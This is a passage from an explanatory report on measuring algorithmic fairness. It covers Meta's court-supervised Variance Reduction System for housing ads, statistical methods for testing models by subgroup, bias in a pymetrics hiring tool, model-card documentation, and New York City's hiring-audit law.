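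### Does improving one metric always worsen another?

Lighthouse Reports compares choosing between fairness metrics to whack-a-mole, saying that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. It says that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to widen the gap in selection rates, in the share of flags that are wrong, or in both.

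The theorems prove only that certain gaps cannot all be zero at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, not that reducing one gap always increases another.

Smart Check's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a random tenth of the flags on non-Dutch applicants and changed nothing else. Right and wrong flags would both fall by a tenth, so the share that are wrong would stay the same.

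| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Original model | After cancelling a tenth of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the whole group | 18.5 points | 13.2 points |
| Wrongly flagged, of the whole group | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 13.6 points |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

Three of the four gaps shrink and the fourth stays the same. This would be a poor policy, since the city would miss more applications with real errors and would have to use nationality in its decisions. But a more accurate model can narrow the gaps without those drawbacks. A perfect model would wrongly flag no one. It would flag 47.0 percent of Dutch and 59.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants, a gap of 12.7 points instead of 18.5.

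The trade-off that Lighthouse Reports observed was still real, and it is common. A city that wants fewer wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants would normally drop the flags it is least sure of, which are wrong more often than the rest. The remaining flags on non-Dutch applicants would then be more reliable, which would widen the gap with Dutch applicants, whose flags were already less reliable. This describes one method of adjusting one model, and a developer can check whether it applies before accepting the wider gap.

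### Meta's numerical promise about housing ads

Amsterdam set its own standard and could abandon the project when the results were bad, whereas Meta promised the US government that it would meet numerical targets that a court could enforce.

In June 2022 the Department of Justice sued Meta for violating the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing. Part of the complaint concerned how Meta delivers ads. An advertiser may want to reach everyone in a city but can't afford to show its ad to all of them, so Meta's algorithms predict who will find the ad relevant. The department alleged that these algorithms relied partly on protected attributes, and that the people who saw a housing ad therefore differed by sex and race from the people the advertiser had chosen.

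Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it had to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It also paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum at the time according to the department's web page on the case.

#### How the metric works

The metric compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by the number of ads they saw in that time. The actual audience is everyone to whom Meta shows the housing ad, weighted by impressions, the number of times the ad appears on their screen.

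For each group g, let E be its share of the eligible audience's impressions and D its share of the ad's impressions. Then

variance = ½ × Σ |E − D|,

where the sum runs over the groups. (This is unrelated to what statisticians call variance.) Suppose an ad has these figures:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible impressions (E) | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
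| Share of the ad's impressions (D) | 62% | 12% | 18% | 8% |
| Difference | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The differences add up to 24 points, but this total counts each misplaced impression twice, once for the group that gained it and once for the group that lost it. Meta would therefore have to move half of that, 12 percent of the ad's impressions, from one group to another to match the eligible audience.

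In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets that rose in three stages during the year. The table shows the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results for September to December 2023. The outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, confirmed these results in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Share of housing ads with | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
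| Variance by sex of at most 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Variance by sex of at most 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Ads with at least 300 impressions had a separate set of slightly lower targets, which Meta also met.

This promise has nearly all the parts of a testable outcome guarantee: a metric, named groups, a tolerance, a population and a period. But it is much weaker than the Justice Department's description of what the system would do. In the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the head of the civil rights division said the department would ensure that the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery of advertisements". The targets allow almost a fifth of larger housing ads to have a variance by race above 10 percent, and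 they set no upper limit on the variance for those ads.

An ad can meet the 10 percent limit and still be delivered very unevenly. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, an ad with 40 percent of its impressions going to men and 60 percent to women has a variance of 10 percent. Men then receive two thirds as many impressions as women, well below the 80 percent threshold in US employment guidelines. If a racial group accounts for 10 percent of the eligible impressions, Meta could show the ad to no one in that group and still meet the limit.

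#### How Meta shifts the audience

Whenever somebody opens a page with space for an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads that target that person. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta chooses each bid for them. VRS works by changing the bid:

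1. Meta runs the ad until enough people have seen it, then measures the audience by sex and estimated race. It does this only for the audience as a whole and adds random noise to protect privacy.
2. When another eligible person appears, a machine learning model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of that person, which does not state their sex or race. It chooses whether to adjust the bid up or down.
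3. Meta multiplies the bid accordingly and holds the auction.
4. Meta measures the audience again from time to time while the ad runs.

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 4, an estimated action rate of 2 percent and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.10, and it loses to a rival ad at 0.11. If too few men have seen the ad and the next person resembles the men in the data, VRS might raise the bid to 5, which would bring the total value to 0.12 and win the auction. The advertiser does not see the change or its effect on the price.

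#### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Department of Justice consented to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly, which rules out mistakes in Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse had no records of individual users to check the totals against, so it tested Meta's methods on artificial data.

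The privacy noise Meta adds affected the results of those tests. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), 96.0 percent of the artificial ads had a variance by race of at most 10 percent when calculated without the noise. With the noise, an average of 85.3 percent did. Over 30 runs, the measured variance of the same unchanged ad ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent. On average the noise makes Meta's results look worse, so it gives little reason to doubt that Meta met the targets.

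Meta's method of estimating race is a bigger worry. Meta uses a person's surname and ZIP code to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group, and assigns them to a group if that probability exceeds 50 percent. When Guidehouse raised the threshold to 60 percent, the share of artificial ads within the 10 percent limit fell to 59.5 percent. Guidehouse accepted the 50 percent threshold because it matches common practice. The real ads may be less sensitive to the threshold than the artificial ones, but Meta met its final target for race by only 1.3 percentage points.

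In the 2024 report, Guidehouse also noted a software fault that had made some of Meta's samples of eligible users too small. Guidehouse estimated that the fault's possible effect was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met each target.

If Meta had missed a target, it would first have had to provide an explanation and a plan to fix the problem. The parties could begin a formal dispute, which might end in court, only after two misses in a row. The court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, shows no filings after January 2023.

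### What the housing promise left out

Guidehouse's job was to check whether Meta met the targets. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked whether meeting the targets helped anyone. They had no inside access, so they bought ads as ordinary customers.

They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. The ads were for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta can reject real housing ads that lack the label. Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours, and each audience came from North Carolina voter records with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. There were 36 pairs, half for measuring race and half for measuring sex.

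VRS did what the settlement required. By race, all 18 ads without VRS had a variance above 10 percent, and all 18 with it had a variance below 10 percent. By sex, 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5 percent without it. Outsiders can't see the eligible audience that Meta uses as its baseline, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS. This weakens the results because it assumes that the system works on average. Still, it is hard to explain why VRS would bring such different ads to similar audiences unless it was steering them toward a common baseline.

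VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 percent. For the hair product, which without VRS Meta's algorithms showed mostly to Black women, the researchers looked at each group separately. In four of six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the ad, which is levelling down. In a fifth comparison, far fewer people in one group saw the ad, without a corresponding gain in the other.

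Some of this loss was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also divided the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of cases, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Ordinary advertisers often can't do this, because they don't know their audience's race and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on it. But Meta could divide the budget for them, using the estimates it already makes for VRS. The researchers present the method as proof that VRS is not the best available system, and warn that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions.

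The settlement allowed these losses because it limits differences between groups but sets no minimum for how many people see an ad. Imana and colleagues identify two more gaps in its terms.

Meta's variance metric counts impressions instead of people. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, an ad that Meta shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

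The other is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally toward the targets, so Meta could comply by correcting small ads and leaving the largest ones alone. To see how much this might matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The largest 19 percent, the share that the race target allows to exceed the 10 percent limit, accounted for 78.9 percent of all impressions. Housing ads may be distributed differently, but if they follow the same pattern, a target that covers 81 percent of them could in principle cover only about 21 percent of their impressions. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta left the largest ads uncorrected. A simple remedy is to set separate targets for large and small ads.

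### After the court's oversight ended

The settlement expired on June 27, 2026, ending Meta's duty to run VRS, meet the targets and pay for a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but it sets no numerical limit of this kind.

Neither Meta nor the Department of Justice appears to have announced whether VRS still operates on housing ads. Little information was public even before the settlement expired. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from the end of 2024. Meta's advertising policy *Discriminatory Practices*, as of late November 2026, still requires advertisers to declare ads for housing, jobs and financial products and to use approved targeting options. It does not mention VRS, and limits on targeting would not correct a skew caused by Meta's own ad delivery algorithms.

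If VRS still runs on housing ads, it is now voluntary there, as it has always been for job and credit ads. Meta's deputy general counsel announced the extension to US job and credit ads in October 2023, with no published targets (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running the hair product ad on three audiences. When they labeled the ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users, close to their estimate of the Black share of the eligible audience. The figure was 55 to 60 percent when they labeled it as a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65 percent without a label. This was only one ad, but its variance by race stayed above 10 percent under both the job and credit labels, for which no court had set a limit.

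## Studies of testing by subgroup

Meta's settlement fixed in advance which groups to compare and how. A developer that tests its own system has to make those choices itself. The usual method is slicing, which researchers also call disaggregated evaluation:

1. Choose the groups and the metric, such as the approval rate for each combination of sex and age band. Each group's data is a slice.
2. Set a minimum number of people, below which a slice gets no result.
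3. Compute the metric for every slice, with an interval that shows its margin of error.
4. Investigate the gaps.

Developers are often tempted to skip uncertainty intervals. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys showing that skipping them leads to false alarms, when a gap is due to chance, and to missed harms, when a small but real gap affects a large group.

### Choices before the test

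*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo et al., 2021) works through the decisions involved in designing a test by subgroup, using face recognition as its example. The most important decision is whether the test is exploratory or confirmatory. An exploratory test looks for possible problems, while a confirmatory test starts with a specific hypothesis and has to rule out other explanations for a gap between subgroups. Barocas, Guo and colleagues think most of the well-known evaluations are exploratory because confirmatory ones are so hard to design.

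In a US government test of face recognition, the software more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian than when they were Black or white. But the time between the photographs also differed between the groups, and faces change with age, so the gap may have had little to do with race.

A tester can hold such a factor constant, but this can hide a real problem. Poor lighting makes faces harder to detect, especially for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only well-lit photographs will miss that gap. Barocas, Guo and colleagues prefer to test under a range of conditions, which is more conclusive but needs much more data.

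The tester also has to decide which part of the system to test. Software can identify a face only after detection software has found one in the picture. A test that uses only pictures in which detection succeeded leaves out everyone whose face the detection software missed.

Existing test data may contain too few people from the groups being studied. "Gender Shades", which found that gender-classification software was least accurate for darker-skinned women, examined two standard collections of photographs and found that these women made up 4.4 and 7.4 percent of the images. It instead used a new collection of official portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries.

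### The arithmetic of forty slices

Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands give 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 slices. A margin of error of two percentage points requires about 4,034 people per slice, by the formula in the section on provable guarantees. If a slice holds 1 percent of the population, a random sample needs about 400,000 people to include that many from that slice. A developer that can recruit people by slice needs only 40 × 4,034, or about 161,000.

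Most test sets are far smaller. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 drawn from the records of diabetes patients in US hospitals. It had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 subgroups by sex, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than 10 people and nearly half had fewer than 25.

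False positive and false negative rates are even harder to measure, because each is calculated from only part of a subgroup. If one in ten patients returns to hospital, the false negative rate for a subgroup of 25 is based on only two or three people.

Testing many slices also produces false alarms. Suppose a model treats all 40 slices identically, and a developer tests each one at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

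1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 percent.

Slices that share a comparison group are not quite independent, which changes that figure, but the developer should still expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms on average.

### Pooling information across slices

One remedy for small slices is to borrow information from the others. A simple version moves each slice's measured rate toward the overall rate:

estimate = overall rate + w × (measured rate − overall rate), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

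τ is how much the true rates typically vary between slices, and σ is the sampling error for this slice. Suppose a hospital's model selects 20 percent of patients overall, and τ is five points. In a slice of 16 people, σ is 10 points, so w is 0.2, and a measured rate of 40 percent gives an estimate of 24 percent. In a slice of 1,600 people, w is 0.96, and the same measured rate gives an estimate of 39 percent.

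Herlihy and colleagues use a more elaborate version, a regression that predicts each slice's rate from its sex, age band and ethnic group, from clinical facts such as earlier hospital visits, and from a separate term for each slice. A penalty keeps most of these terms at zero unless the data strongly support them. To test the method, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true rates, and drew repeated samples of 5,000. Pooling gave much more accurate estimates than measuring each slice separately, especially in slices of 25 people or fewer. It also narrowed the intervals by up to 20 percent and kept them about as reliable.

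Pooling assumes that slices resemble one another, at least when they share an attribute. This is often true, but the developer is looking for exceptions. If the true rate in the slice of 16 is 40 percent, the estimate of 24 percent hides most of the gap. The regression would detect the exception with enough data, but a small slice has too little.

The regression can also help a developer check whether a model's poor results for older Black women are what one would expect from its results for older people, Black people and women. In the diabetes data, selection rates and false positive rates still differed between groups after Herlihy and colleagues accounted for clinical history. They detected no differences in false negative rates, but the intervals were so wide that they declined to call those rates equal.

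### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for false alarms, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 40 slices, a gap counts only if its p-value is below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less, however the tests are related. But it makes confidence intervals about 1.65 times as wide. Restoring the original margin of error takes 2.7 times as many people, so the sample of 400,000 would have to grow to about 1.1 million.

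The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false. To hold that rate at 10 percent, the developer sorts the 40 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on in steps of 0.0025. The developer then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that slice and all those before it. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, this method flags four slices and Bonferroni's flags one.

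The standard proof for this method assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and tests on overlapping slices may not meet that assumption. Both methods assume that the developer counts every test it ran. A developer that tests 200 slices but reports and corrects for only 40 has corrected for too few tests.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* argues that falsely flagging a group does less damage than falsely certifying one as fair, so it uses a looser standard for flags than for certifications. Its example covers 58 groups defined by race, sex and age in the COMPAS data. It flags groups whose false positive rate is more than five percentage points above the average, and aims for no more than 10 percent of flags to be false.

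### Searching for badly served slices

Testing a list of 40 slices will miss a problem with a group that isn't on the list, such as applicants who have returned from a career break. Slice discovery methods search the data for groups on which a model does badly. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods searched the recorded columns, so they could find only groups that somebody had thought to record. Later methods, such as *Domino* (2022), convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its content, then look for clusters of similar examples with many errors. A person then describes what the examples in a cluster have in common.

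Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether those descriptions are correct. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from a method called PlaneSpot, and some were random collections of errors. The students described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers tested each description on more photographs that matched it. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

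| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically clear. How well a description fitted the photographs barely predicted whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent for the two methods overall. The three students who saw each group all agreed on a description only a quarter of the time.

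A description that fits a group of errors well can mislead, because the methods select errors. Suppose a model misses 10 percent of trains in snow and 10 percent of all other trains. Among 1,000 photographs of trains in snow it makes 100 mistakes, and a search could easily group 20 of them, which would look like a problem with snow. To check, the developer has to gather snowy photographs regardless of whether the model got them right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) offers a tool for this, which tries to find every example that fits a description.

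Newer methods still face an easier test than the one Johnson and colleagues set. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures success partly by taking the ten examples that a method places most confidently in a slice and counting how many belong to a weak slice the researchers already knew about. This count does not show how well the method finds weak slices they did not know about.

A search also involves very many comparisons. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied this using a language model's answers to questions rather than decisions about people. On samples from two public benchmarks, a search tool found groups of questions with high error rates. The researchers then tested 48 properties of the questions, such as length and subject, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

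The samples had only 150 and 115 questions, so the analysis could easily have missed real patterns. In simulations of the larger sample, the procedure confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10 percent of the time. It reached 80 percent only when the true gap was about 36 points.

### When nobody has recorded the group

Many organizations have no record of people's ethnic group. A common American substitute, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from surname and address:

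P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group).

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain neighborhood. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so someone with that surname in that neighborhood has a 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67 percent chance of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Many Black and white Americans share surnames such as Williams, so their estimates depend heavily on address and are poor in mixed neighborhoods.

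The developer can assign each person to the more likely group, much as Meta did, or count them as 67 percent of a Black applicant and 33 percent of a white one. Either method can give the wrong gap in approval rates between the groups. For example, two neighborhoods might each have 1,000 loan applicants, one 80 percent Black and the other 80 percent white, with no useful information in the surnames. The lender might approve 30 percent of applicants in the first neighborhood and 50 percent in the second, regardless of race, or it might approve 30 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants in both neighborhoods.

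| What decides approval | True gap | Gap with likelier group | Gap with fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood only | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| Race only | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |

Assigning each person to the likelier group overstates the gap in the first case and understates it in the second. Fractions give the right answer only if race makes no difference among people with the same surname and address, so they miss much of the gap when a lender treats Black and white neighbors differently, which is the clearest kind of discrimination. Barocas, Guo and colleagues also question the ethics of imposing a racial label on people who never gave one.

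*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for the gap between groups instead of a single figure. In its example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and the census shows the ethnic makeup of each occupation. Many joint distributions of savings, occupation and ethnicity could fit both sources. The method computes the gap for each one and reports the smallest and largest.

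The range of possible gaps can be too wide to be useful. Suppose 1,000 applicants share an occupation in which 40 percent of people belong to a minority. If the bank approves 980 of them, the minority's approval rate is between 5 points below and 3.3 points above everyone else's. If it approves 500, the approved applicants could include none of the minority or all of it, and the gap could be up to 83 points in either direction.

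In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables, the range always contained the true impact ratio. The average over all possible combinations is less useful. It was close to the truth across the simulations as a whole, but the errors in individual cases had a spread of about 0.41, too much to tell a ratio of 0.7 from one of 0.9. The method also assumes that the bank's loan applicants resemble the census population in their occupations, which may not be true.

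### A hiring tool that looked fair on average

Even when groups are recorded and the data cover millions of decisions, a test that divides the results only by race can miss a gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random players, and tried to remove bias from every model.

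Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 90 percent, well above the 80 percent threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had published a similar result earlier.

US guidelines apply the 80 percent rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio of selection rates between groups was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

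| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Adverse impact, after Benjamini–Hochberg | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those 82 or 47 positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

If those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the 26 and 15 percent as shares of applicants. They are shares of applications; the shares of applicants are 31 and 19 percent.)

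The correction removed 54 of the 136 positions for Black applicants, but Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

An invented example shows how pooling hides such gaps. Each group sends 1,000 applications to each job.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
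|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse job | 600 | 600 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1,200 of 2,000 | 1,020 of 2,000 | 0.85 |

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a different example from Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, in which a model favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs, so the two biases cancel out. She called that "roughly the pattern we found". Some cancelling probably happened, but only four positions, or 0.5 percent, had adverse impact against white applicants after correction. Dilution by the many positions with small gaps, as in the table, probably explains more than cancelling does.

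Grouping positions by broad type of work was not enough to reveal the problem either. In almost every group, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was above 0.8, even though individual positions failed. The exception was architecture and engineering, which averaged 0.65 but had only eight positions with enough data.

Splitting applicants by sex as well as race increased the measured adverse impact. Black women submitted 44 percent of their applications to positions that had adverse impact against them. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. When there are more groups, the highest of their noisy rates tends to be higher.

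About 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the affected positions and applications. Stanford University (2026) reported in June that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. They had no data on who would have done the job well, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

The study also found a harm that no comparison of groups would reveal. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. One vendor's models, all using the same stored game results, tended to reject the same people.

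### Why slices go untested

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein et al., 2019) reports interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267 more. Many had no demographic data on individuals, and teams found it hard to anticipate which groups their product might fail. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio et al., 2022) describes interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. These practitioners had trouble choosing metrics and groups and collecting the data, and business pressure led them to put customers ahead of marginalized groups.

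Missing data is partly a legal problem. Ramineni and colleagues note that European data protection law heavily restricts the collection and use of protected attributes, and that outside auditors often get no applicant data. Even when the data exist, Herlihy and colleagues say, analysts usually drop small slices or merge them into a category such as "other", which can combine groups that have little in common. Software can build in the same choice. In *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing models by subgroup, the user sets a minimum slice size and a limit on how many attributes to combine.

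### What a developer can promise

A lender with 40 slices could promise this:

"Every three months we will compare approval rates for 40 groups, defined by the sex, ethnic group and age band that applicants report, separately for each loan product. For every group we will publish the number of applicants, the approval rate, a confidence interval corrected for 40 comparisons, and the smallest gap we had an 80 percent chance of detecting. We will list groups with fewer than 100 applicants as untested. We will test any flagged group again on new applications and publish the result."

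A customer can judge how much weight to give "no gap found" from the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. If the lender approves about 30 percent of applicants and uses Bonferroni's correction, comparing a subgroup of 1,000 people with a much larger remainder gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about six percentage points. With a subgroup of 100, the gap would have to be about 19 points for the same chance of detection. If the lender tests several loan products, it has to correct for 40 comparisons on each, which raises both figures.

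## Studies of documentation, audits and monitoring

The lender that promised to test 40 groups might never do it, or might publish figures that nobody can check. Researchers have examined how well organizations keep promises to document their models, submit them to audits and monitor them after release.

### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and other researchers took the idea from the electronics industry, where parts come with a sheet listing their properties. A datasheet should explain the dataset's purpose, whom the records describe, how people collected and labeled the data, which uses the dataset suits and who maintains it. A datasheet for a table of past loans would disclose that the table omits applicants the lender refused.

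A model card describes a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and other researchers proposed in 2019 that the card should state the model's intended uses, training and test data, known limitations, and test results for separate groups and combinations of groups.

Few cards do. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8 percent) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The table shows how often developers had filled in four of the standard sections.

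| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 26.9 percent of the evaluation sections, or about 4 percent of all cards, gave results, usually as averages over a whole test set. The researchers found sections by keyword and used software to sort their contents, so they probably missed some. Still, the share of cards with a limitations or evaluation section fell over time.

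The environmental section was the least common, but 85 percent of those included came from software that builds a model and automatically writes part of its card. A tool that calculated error rates by group and added them to the card might make that information more common too, at least where the test data record each person's group.

Companies that build large general-purpose models also leave a lot undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall reflects new indicators and newly added companies, but some companies stopped disclosing information they had shared before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but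 in 2025 it did not.

The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. They reported many evaluations, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The index measures disclosure, so a high score is not evidence of fairness. A company that reported a large gap between groups would get as much credit as one that reported a small gap.

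### Does documentation change outcomes?

Liang and colleagues ran a small trial to test whether detailed model cards increase downloads. One of them wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared the change in downloads between the three weeks before and after with the change for 92 similar models. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, against 2.4 percent in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29 percent, with no clear change in the comparison group. Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after the first batch and may have hidden an effect, but together the two results are weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

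The trial did not measure whether anyone chose a more suitable model or treated people more equally. Neither this trial nor the transparency index provides evidence that documentation narrows gaps between groups. Documentation could plausibly help, but only if somebody reads it and acts on it. For example, a hospital might read on a model's card that the model had never been tested on children and decide not to use it for them.

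An outsider can check whether a model card exists and which sections are empty, and can rerun the tests if the developer has released both the model and the test data. Datasheets are harder to check, because an outsider who cannot see the data has to trust the description.

### What New York's hiring audits compute

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

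The audit compares people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 130 of them are men, the selection rates are 13 percent for men and 7 percent for women, and the ratio is 0.54.

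The city sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law requires nothing of an employer whose audit finds a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision, or how the auditor gets access to the algorithm.

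### Who published an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large check. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After verifying the results and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

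These figures do not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers had to comply. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, companies essentially decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. Two employers can use identical software and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, because one gives the score slightly more weight.

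Of the 391 employers examined, 18 published the required audit. The compliance rate was therefore below 5 percent if the law covered all 391, but 100 percent if it covered only those 18. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, that a missing audit does not show that an employer broke the law. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have judged its tool exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden bad results. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

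Employers' discretion also skews the published results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. But auditors told other researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Suppose 200 employers commission audits and half of them find a ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results publish them and only two with bad results do, 91 percent of the published audits will show no ratio below 0.8.

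Although the city sets no minimum ratio, an employer has a reason to hide a bad result, because a rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use the figure in a lawsuit. The city's maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, about $547,500 a year, may be a smaller risk than the lawsuit.

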